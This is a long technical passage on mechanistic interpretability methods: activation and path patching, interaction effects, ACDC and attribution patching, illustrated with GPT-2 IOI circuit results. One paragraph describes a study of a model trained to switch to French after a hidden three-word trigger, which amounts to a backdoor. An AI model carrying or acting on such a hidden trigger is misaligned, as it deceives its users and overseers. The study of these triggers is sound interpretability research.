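The order broadly fits the theory, but the low correlations exaggerate how much the two methods disagree about heads that matter. Most heads have almost no effect on a given task, yet swapping two of them affects a rank correlation as much as swapping two important heads. In GPT-2 small, with unrelated names, the head ranked 19th by denoising has an effect of 0.020 and the head ranked 123rd has an effect of −0.008. So more than a hundred of the 144 heads lie within a range of 0.03, where a tiny interaction can reorder them. The values for individual heads are therefore better evidence than the correlations. GPT-2 medium and XL have many more heads, so reordering among unimportant heads may also account for part of their lower correlations.

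This problem rarely appears in a common kind of test model. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-written program into transformer weights, so the right answer is known in advance. Tracr stores each variable of the program in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can interact with the rest only if a later operation combines it with something else that the corruption also changed, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or input. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where the patch had any effect. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the difficulty that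 arises in trained ones.

### The IOI heads, measured both ways

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. In the corrupted prompts, three unrelated names replaced the originals, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These are some of the results, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
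|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Its clean output strongly promotes "Mary", so inserting that output into a run where nothing else favours "Mary" has a large effect. Corrupting 9.9 in the clean run reduces the model's performance only slightly, partly because other heads change their output in response. For head 9.6, even the sign of the measured effect differs between the two methods. The head copies the right name, yet corrupting it in the clean run raises the logit difference, so noising alone would make it look harmful.

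Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern, ranking first by noising and 133rd by denoising. It helps turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and does not contain "Mary" or "John", so redirecting the name movers could at most make them copy "Alice" instead of "Bob". The same reasoning applies to the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only 5.5 does by denoising, at 19th.

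These failures depend on the prompts as well as on the direction of patching. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings almost match. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising then ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, not even head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names. The two methods can therefore agree while missing the same heads, so their agreement doesn't show that a search is complete.

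The table also reports effects averaged over prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than the average effect. With 1,000 pairs the averages are still precise, but they are a poor guide to what a head does on any one prompt.

### Sets of heads and cross-interaction

Researchers usually patch heads one at a time and then make claims about groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect of a set of components equals the sum of their separate noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets. Their cross-interactions might all be negligible, but researchers cannot tell from single-head measurements.

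For a pair of components, writing N for a noising effect, the cross-interaction is

xINT(A, B) = N(A and B together) − N(A) − N(B)

The cross-interaction is the change in A's noising effect once B is already corrupted. Its sign is the opposite of the single-component interaction's, which can be confusing. For y = min(A, B), corrupting either component lowers y by 1 and corrupting both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while the single-component interaction is +1 for each component. For y = max(A, B), corrupting either component leaves y unchanged and corrupting both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1, while the single-component interaction is −1.

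The groups of heads in the IOI circuit mostly behave as expected from their roles. Each of the four S-inhibition heads depends on the nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position, and all 36 pairs have negative cross-interactions, as in an AND gate. The strongest, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5.

However, a positive value does not always indicate an OR gate. Heads 8.6 and 10.7 have a cross-interaction of +0.630, but they are not substitutes for each other. Corrupting 8.6 roughly halves the harm done by 10.7, a negative name mover. The noising effect of 10.7 rises from −1.25 to −0.62, which makes the cross-interaction positive. Interpreting a cross-interaction therefore requires knowing the signs of the separate effects.

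The MLP layers of the greater-than circuit give a clearer case of overlap. An earlier account described the first few MLPs as a chain in which most depend on the ones before. Layers in such a chain should have negative cross-interactions, and most of the pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested do, but MLPs 1 and 2 have a positive one. Ablating MLP 1 had an effect of 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 had an effect of 0.517, while ablating both had an effect of 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Scores for single layers would have understated the pair's importance.

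Cross-interaction can also arise in denoising. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together on factual questions, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects, depending on how many layers they restored. A plot made this way therefore shows the joint effect of a block of layers and can make a single layer look more important than it is.

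The most surprising result comes from disabling whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from the prompts with unrelated names and measured the fall in the logit difference:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.68 |
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |

Ablating the circuit alone does more damage than ablating every head in the model, and it did so in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Only heads move information between positions, so replacing all 144 makes the final position the same as on the corrupted prompt. The figure of 3.68 is therefore the whole gap between the clean and corrupted scores. Ablating only the circuit pushes the model past the corrupted score, towards the wrong name.

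The cross-interaction between the circuit and the remaining 118 heads is −2.52. While the circuit is intact, ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, the same heads push the output towards "John", and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Whether these heads contribute to the task therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact. Tests that evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it measure the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit works.

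### Is either number the head's own effect?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" and say it flows exclusively through the component. On this view, noising measures the same effect plus an interaction that raises or lowers it. The algebra is right, but the description claims too much, because in their proof denoising holds the rest of the model (the bypass) at its corrupted values rather than removing it. The 2.575 for head 9.9 is what the head contributes when the other components have processed a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol, and a different corrupted sentence could give a different figure.

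Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on which prompt is the baseline. With the clean prompt as baseline, the pure effect in the four-run example would be −2.5, and the effect that includes the interaction would be −2.5 + 1.5 = −1. Either number can be interpreted as the head's effect only if the report also states what the rest of the model was doing.

The choice between noising and denoising depends on what the researcher wants to know. Noising shows how much the model relies on a head while it performs the task, with everything else in its usual state. Denoising shows how much of the behaviour the head's output can produce when the other components are not supplied with their clean state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information about the model rather than as an error to remove. That recommendation does not depend on calling either effect pure.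 Following it takes little extra compute, because the four runs needed for both effects also give the interaction.

### The choice of corruption and metric

The corrupted prompt provides the background for denoising, and the metric is part of the function Ψ whose curvature produces the interaction. Changing either one can therefore change the results for the same head in the same model. Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices in 2023, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their comparison covered only denoising and is now partly of historical interest.

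Researchers compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Gaussian noising, which earlier work on factual recall had made popular, adds large random numbers to the embeddings of key tokens. Symmetric token replacement swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark or name for another. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noising produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as token replacement did. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper peak, so noising does not always exaggerate the peak.

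In clean runs, the IOI name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but under noise the name movers gave one name 0.26 and the other 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference under token replacement but only 49% of it under noise. The noise had apparently disrupted other parts of the mechanism that the restored heads rely on. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they recommend token replacement wherever suitable matched prompts exist.

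The choice of which tokens to corrupt also mattered. The sweep that found only one of the three name movers corrupted the second occurrence of the subject. With the first two names corrupted instead, almost all the methods found all three.

Zhang and Nanda preferred the logit difference to the probability of the right answer as a metric, mainly because a probability cannot fall below zero. In their corrupted IOI runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which narrowly missed their detection threshold, although the head was detectable with the logit difference. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the probability fell to 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detectable by probability.

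Measuring probability can also create an interaction between heads that doesn't exist in the logits. Suppose that only two names are possible, the logit difference in the corrupted run is −4, and each of two heads adds 2. Denoising either head then raises the logit difference by 2, and noising it lowers the difference by 2. But the probability of the right name is 0.02 with neither head, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so denoising a head raises the probability by 0.10 and noising it lowers the probability by 0.38.

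Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a recovery. If the clean and corrupted scores are 3.56 and −3.56, a patch that makes the two names' logits equal scores 0, which normalises to 0.5, as if half of the behaviour had been restored. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the logit for "Mary" rose or only the logit for "John" fell.

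Later studies have largely kept both recommendations. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), on transformers that find formulas to fit data, avoids noise and zero ablation for Zhang and Nanda's reason, and instead patches with averages or with the values from related tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on counting letters, measures the effect of patching with a logit-based score because a probability-based score overreacted to small changes when the right answer was already suppressed. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a classifier of particle collisions, reports a more basic problem with noise, which drove the model so far towards one class that the gap between clean and corrupted scores changed sign. Recovery scores divide by this gap, so the results were not comparable with those from realistic corruptions.

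Noise can mislead in some layers and not in others. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a hidden three-word trigger. They repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, corrupting the trigger once with noise and once with neutral English words. The two methods agreed in late layers, but in early layers, restoring the residual stream at the final position recovered much less of the switch under noise than under neutral words. The heads that assemble the trigger's meaning there still had to read from the trigger's own positions, where the noise had left nothing coherent. A weak denoising effect in those layers would therefore have reflected the state of the surrounding tokens as much as the restored information.

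## How is an effect traced along one path?

Patching a head can change the input of every later component, so the score combines the effects of all routes from the head to the logits. Noising head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, but that number doesn't show whether the head affects the logits directly, through the name movers' queries, or by some other route. Path patching separates these routes by changing only what one component (the sender) contributes to one chosen input of another (the receiver), while everything else that reads from the sender still gets its normal output.

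### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to map the IOI circuit. Their corrupted prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones. Take head 8.6 as the sender and the query of name mover 9.9 as the receiver, both at the final "to". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the output of 8.6.
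3. Run the clean prompt again with 8.6 overwritten by its corrupted output and every other head frozen, which means overwritten by its own saved clean output. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute as usual. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time with nothing frozen, replacing only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one. Everything after 9.9 recomputes.
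5. Subtract the new logit difference from the clean one, and average over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

Step 3 freezes the other heads because 8.6 might otherwise change one of them, which would then change 9.9. Step 4 reopens all routes beyond the receiver, so the experiment isolates the connection from 8.6 to 9.9 but not any particular route from 9.9 to the logits.

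Step 3 leaves the MLPs free to respond, which is a choice. The alternatives test different things:

| Held at clean values in step 3 | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|
| All other heads and all MLPs | The single edge from sender to receiver |
| All other heads | The edge, plus every route through MLPs at the same position |
| Nothing | Every route from sender to receiver, including those through other heads |

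If the receiver is the logits, the last row is ordinary noising.

The second row can cover many paths. One MLP lies between heads 8.6 and 9.9, so there are two routes, one through it and one around it. Eight MLPs lie between duplicate token head 0.1 and S-inhibition head 8.6, and a signal can pass through any subset of them, which gives 2⁸ = 256 routes. Wang and colleagues count all of these as one direct effect, because they use "direct" to mean "not through another attention head".

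The choice of which components to freeze can determine whether an effect appears. Suppose that a head writes a vector that has no direct effect on the logits, and a later MLP converts it into one that raises the logit for "Mary". The head then has a clear effect on the logits when the MLPs are free to change, but none when they are frozen. If instead the head raises the "Mary" logit directly and a later MLP cancels the increase, the effect appears only when the MLPs are frozen. A null result from path patching therefore applies only to the paths that the experiment left open, and readers can't tell which paths those were unless the report states what was frozen.

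### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output. They took the final residual stream at the token "to" as the receiver and patched the path to it from each head in turn. A few heads in the late layers had large effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it.

Head 9.6 looked harmful when Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the whole head, but it clearly helps along its direct path alone. The two experiments don't match exactly, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the head at every position and Wang and colleagues only at "to". But the likely explanation is that later heads' outputs change when 9.6 changes, and path patching prevents this by freezing them.

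Path patching alone identifies only which heads matter, as *The Same But Different* (2024) notes, so each step also needed evidence of what the heads do. The three positive heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. The more they attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also checked whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative heads, the same test with the sign reversed gave 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. These results are the basis for the labels "name mover" and "negative name mover".

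The next step was to find what the name movers depend on. A head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and Wang and colleagues tested only the queries. They set aside the values because the heads seemed simply to copy whatever was there. They set aside the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence and the model reads from left to right, so the key at "Mary" can't contain the fact that "John" will later be repeated. That argument is reasonable, but they didn't test the key and value routes, so the absence of those routes from the circuit diagram is not an experimental finding.

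Four heads affected the logit difference through the queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four paths at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads themselves attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, which suggested that they fetch something from that position. Repeating the procedure on their inputs led to the earlier groups:

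| Receiver | Heads with an effect along the path | Other inputs of the receiving heads |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, at "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; 10.7 and 11.10 with the opposite sign | None |
| Name movers' queries, at "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Keys and values not tested |
| S-inhibition heads' values, at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Queries tested, no significant effect |
| S-inhibition heads' keys, at the second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9; 0.1 and 3.0 with the opposite sign | As above |
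| Induction heads' keys, at "went" | 2.2, 4.11 | Queries tested, no significant effect |

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads and work against it through those heads' keys. Patching either head as a whole would measure only the net effect, which would be zero if the two paths were equally strong, even though the head used both.

Attention patterns again separated the duplicate token heads from the induction heads, and the difference held outside the IOI prompts. On random tokens repeated in the same order, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct patterns, and Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" members of the same groups.

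Tracing the heads didn't establish exactly what information they send. Part of it is the position of the first "John", which seems to be a relative position. Patching the S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts that had a longer opening, but the same distance between the two occurrences of the name, barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads produce this signal.

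The MLPs are a larger gap. The task depends on them, since ablating all but the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Every path experiment also let their outputs change, so an arrow between two heads in the circuit diagram may represent a signal that an MLP transforms on the way.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues patched a path that might matter and looked for a change in the output. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues instead patched every path outside a hypothesized set and checked whether the output stayed the same, as it should if the set contains every path that matters.

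Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times because it has four paths to the output: straight through, through f₀ only, through f₁ only, and through both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own label:

y = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Each label can now take its value from either of two prompts. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use what f₀ writes, the researcher sets x₃ to its value on the other prompt and leaves the others unchanged. The same expansion works for any network that is a graph without loops. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, however, so the software has to reuse repeated terms.

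The score compares the average change in the output with the change from patching every path:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths patched) / (average change with all paths patched)

A perfect hypothesis scores 100%. One that is only as good as the hypothesis that no path matters scores 0%, and a worse one can score below zero.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard account, an early head records at each position which token came before, and the induction head looks for records that match its current token. This requires the path from the early head into the induction head's keys, and the plain token embeddings in its queries and values. They measured the change in the model's loss on the actual next token, over ordinary web text. In this experiment, 0% on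 their scale corresponds to the claim that the two induction heads don't matter at all.

| Paths counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Plus routes by which early heads pass on the current token | 48.6% |
| Plus routes from other recent tokens, so the match can be longer than one token | 55.2% |
| Plus routes for a second behaviour, repeating words that tend to recur | 73.5% |

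The standard account identifies the right heads but leaves out most of their input. An experiment on whole heads could not have detected this, because it would have confirmed the two induction heads in all four cases. Examining the tokens where the third hypothesis failed revealed the second behaviour, in which one of the two heads raises the score of words that have appeared before, such as "Newport", even without a matching context.

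Even a high-scoring hypothesis can fail badly on a rare kind of input, because the score is an average. When several paths do the same job, a hypothesis that includes most of them can also score near 100% while leaving out others that contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, where knowing most of the votes is enough to know the result.

### The recanting witness

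The effect along one path, called a path-specific effect, is often impossible to measure in human studies. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure, high blood pressure causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which affects recovery. Blood pressure also affects recovery directly. The path-specific effect through aspirin is the part of the drug's effect on recovery that runs from blood pressure to headaches to aspirin to recovery.

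Isolating that path would require a patient's aspirin use to respond to raised blood pressure while the rest of the body responded to normal blood pressure. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) called a variable in this position a recanting witness. The name compares the variable's two conflicting values to a witness giving testimony and then retracting it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it as a variable that lies both on the path under study and on a bypass around the mediator, and note that standard experiments cannot recover the path's effect when such a variable exists.

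The usual assumptions don't help either, because cross-world independence fails here. The aspirin a patient would take on the drug depends on their blood pressure on the drug, while their recovery off the drug depends on their blood pressure off it. The effect along this path depends on how these two blood pressures are related within the same patient, and no trial observes both in one patient. Two populations could therefore give identical results in every possible trial and still differ in this effect.

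Recanting witnesses are everywhere in a transformer, because the residual stream carries every component's output to all later layers. Head 8.6 feeds the query of 9.9, and it also feeds 10.0, the MLPs and the logits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suspect that patching may fail to isolate a component's contribution. The suspicion is justified, but the difficulty differs from the one in medicine. In step 3 of the algorithm, 9.9 receives the corrupted output of 8.6, and in step 4 everything else receives the clean output. Because the researcher can send both outputs of the same head to different places, the effect along the path can be computed rather than estimated. The researcher still has to decide what value the other paths should have in the meantime.

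### When path effects do not add up

A small example shows why that value matters. Let b = a and y = a + 2b + ab, and let a move from 1 to 0. There are two paths from a to y, one direct and one through b. Giving each path its own value of a produces four cases:

| a on the direct path | a on the path through b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing only the direct path lowers y by 2, and changing only the path through b lowers it by 3. Changing both lowers it by 4, which is 1 less than the sum of the separate effects. The product ab contributes 1 to the original total and disappears when either path changes, so the separate effects count it twice. This is the interaction term from the comparison of noising and denoising, here between two paths.

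Working upwards from the bottom row gives different answers. Restoring the direct path alone raises y by 1, and restoring the path through b alone raises it by 2, for a total of 3. Changing the paths in sequence always gives a total of 4, but the split depends on the order. Each path accounts for 2 if the direct path is changed first, while the path through b accounts for 3 and the direct path for 1 if the path through b is changed first. As with single heads, a statement such as "this path carries 75% of the effect" needs to specify the state of the rest of the system.

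Wang and colleagues found that the two signals from the S-inhibition heads, the position of the repeated name and its identity, combine almost additively. They scored each signal as 1 when it was original, −1 when it was reversed, and 0 for an unrelated name. The logit difference was then about 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The two signals travel together rather than along separate paths, but the result shows that additivity should be checked and can roughly hold.

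When a researcher patches several paths at once, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend taking all the replacement values from the same second prompt. If three components compute the same thing and a later one averages them, patching each from a different prompt produces a mixture that no real prompt would produce. However, using one prompt can give a null result because effects cancel. If one path carries x and another carries −x, patching either alone changes the output, but patching both together changes nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept calling the pair unimportant because it has no joint effect on the prompts under study. A researcher who wants to know which parts of the model are active would instead call the pair important.

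Like activation patching, path patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", with a number in place of N, and measured how often the continuation was also a number. The baseline was 88.1%. Patching all the paths through head 5.6 with values from a different number gave 88.0%, while adding noise to the input gave 82.5%. For head 6.1, the figures were 88.3% and 83.9%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these heads help signal that the token is a number. If so, swapping one number for another preserves that signal, while noise destroys it.

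### Three studies from 2026

Recent studies adapt these methods to larger models and harder tasks, and differ in how much their results say about a path.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with versions that say "indeed" in place of "not", mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models preferred the right answer to the negated prompts in only 50.5% and 45.2% of cases. But replacing "indeed" with "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction in 97.4% and 95.1% of pairs, so something in the models does respond to "not".

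To find it, they replaced the attention outputs at the last token, over a window of several layers, with those from the "indeed" prompt. In all other layers, they froze the attention patterns and let the MLPs recompute. They then counted how often the model's preference changed from the right answer to the wrong one. The strongest effects came from the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama. A second method, which stopped the last token from attending to anything except itself and the first token, pointed to the same region. This method brings in nothing from the other prompt, so information about "indeed" can't have caused the damage.

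Freezing only the attention patterns leaves more routes open than freezing whole heads, since a later head can still pass on changed information from the last token, but it closes any route that works by redirecting attention. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work this way, so a test of this design would miss their effect on the name mover heads. The path claim is therefore that middle-layer attention affects the answer without changing later heads' attention patterns. If negation also works by redirecting attention, these experiments would not detect it.

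The path result also doesn't show what the middle layers contribute. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian" or only suppresses amphibians. They converted the attention outputs directly into scores for each word and asked another language model to look for related words. It found words that fit the negated phrase among the most promoted words in more than 80% of examples, and words for the negated concept among the most suppressed in more than 30%. They conclude that the model does both, but mostly builds the representation. The test was lenient, because one suitable word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough. They also only observed the outputs and did not intervene to test whether later layers use those words.

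In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used path patching to find a chain of heads, which is closer to the method's original purpose. Their prompts put objects into seven boxes, change the contents, and end with a question such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B they looked for heads that affect the log probability of the right object, and found four groups. The first binds objects to boxes, the next two pass on the position of the right object, and the last retrieves it. They ran the search once for objects from the opening description and once for objects that a later sentence puts into a box. The two chains share some heads in the last two groups and very few in the first two. Yet when the researchers patched one chain's activations into the other, the first groups were the most interchangeable. Two tasks can therefore use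 mechanisms that have the same function but are made up of different heads.

The search worked less well for sentences that remove an object. Tang and colleagues explain that patching is poorly suited to detecting removal, which shows up as the absence of a signal, and that matched prompts are hard to write because an object must be present to be removed. Their first attempts to find a specific circuit failed. Using classifiers trained on the activations, they then found a mechanism that the circuit search had missed. The model marks the object as removed, regardless of the box. Erasing the mark made the model name the object again. If this account is right, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should make the model forget a hat that is in Box 3, which happened in 84% of test cases.

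In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) asked how the balance of evidence in a prompt affects a model's answer. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, with either 50 B's and 150 C's or the reverse, and measured how the logit difference between two arbitrary answer words changed. They then searched for small sets of heads whose ablation at the last position removed this change.

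| Order of the symbols | Effect of the counts on the logit difference | Heads ablated | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 0.239 | 1 | 90.6% |
| All C's first | 1.965 | 12 | 65.5% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 91.6% |
| Random | 3.184 | About 7 | 86.6% |

Random sets of heads from the same layers removed only 2% to 7%. The smallest effect had the most compact result, a single head. Li and colleagues also took eight heads selected on symbolic prompts with yes/no answers and tested them on written reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets.

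This is good evidence that a few heads matter for both kinds of prompt, but it isn't evidence about a particular path. Li and colleagues froze nothing, so the effects include every route from the heads' outputs to the answer, along with any resulting changes in later layers. They say the heads need not form a circuit that works by itself. To claim that the heads write the answer directly, they would have to repeat the ablation with the later heads frozen.

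## How far can fast approximations be trusted?

Activation patching and path patching need at least one extra run of the model for every component or path tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that exact scores take two forward passes per edge per prompt. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million passes. Larger models have far more edges. Researchers therefore automate the search or estimate most effects instead of measuring them. Either shortcut can miss a component that matters.

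### Pruning edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search but still patches each edge it tests. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the logits. At each component it noises the incoming edges in turn and measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

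KL after removal − KL before removal < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Removed edges stay corrupted while the search tests the rest.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. An edge's absence is less informative. The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence but not the total increase, so with τ = 0.01, a thousand removals that each add 0.009 would raise it by 9. On IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, since removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it kept them only at very small thresholds. On two programs compiled with Tracr, it did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation. Whether ACDC keeps an edge therefore depends on the threshold, the metric and how activations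 are replaced, as well as on the model.

### Estimating every effect from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the patched runs with a calculation. Let a be a component's output in the run that the researcher wants to patch, a′ its output in the other run, and M the metric. The exact effect is M(a′) − M(a). The estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

where ∇M(a), the gradient, gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the component's output. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this for every component. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore cover the whole model.

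The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate from a to a′. Suppose a name mover's attention weight on "Mary" is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and the metric is 4σ(s). In the clean run s is 6, so the weight is 0.998. A patch lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.119, and the exact effect is −3.51. But the metric is saturated, or nearly flat, at s = 6. Its slope there is 0.0099, and multiplying by the change of −8 gives −0.08, about 2% of the true effect. If we start from the corrupted run instead, the slope is 0.42 and the estimate is 3.36, close to the exact 3.51. The same head can therefore look irrelevant or important depending on the direction of the patch, even though the exact effects in this example are equal in size.

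Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same formula to edges. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. This works because the sender's output is one term in the receiver's input.

Integrated gradients reduce the saturation problem by averaging the gradient over several points between a and a′. In the example, five evenly spaced points give −3.55. A faster variant that averages only the gradients at the two ends gives −1.72, about half the true effect.

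*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares the compute needed for two common ways of adding integrated gradients to EAP. EAP-IG-inputs blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations themselves, layer by layer. With the usual five steps and the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, EAP-IG-inputs needs on the order of 5 passes and EAP-IG-activations on the order of 60. With enough steps, integrated gradients converge on the exact effect, but only if the component under test is the only one that changes along the path. Blending the inputs changes every component at once, so EAP-IG-inputs loses this guarantee.

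### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the error of attribution patching into two parts:

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. The first part measures how much the metric curves along the patch, and the remainder depends on how fast that curvature changes.

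One study found that most of the curvature comes from the network's response after the component, rather than from the component's own non-linear function. For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

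Zhang and Wang use this result to criticise earlier fixes, including AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues published in 2024. AtP* addresses two known failures, which occur when a and a′ lie in different regions of a non-linear function, as in the example above, and when opposing effects cancel. For example, if one route raises the logit difference by 2 and another lowers it by 1.5, underestimating the first by 0.5 makes a real effect of 0.5 disappear. Zhang and Wang class AtP* as a local correction and therefore incomplete, but they left it out of their main comparison because it works at a different level of detail. Their criticism of it is therefore based on the failure of local corrections in general.

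The proposed second-order correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. A second backward pass computes the product Hδ without building the full Hessian H. For large patches, the method divides the path into several steps and corrects each one. In the saturated example, the one-step correction changes the estimate only from −0.08 to −0.39, while five steps give −3.68.

The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

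| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

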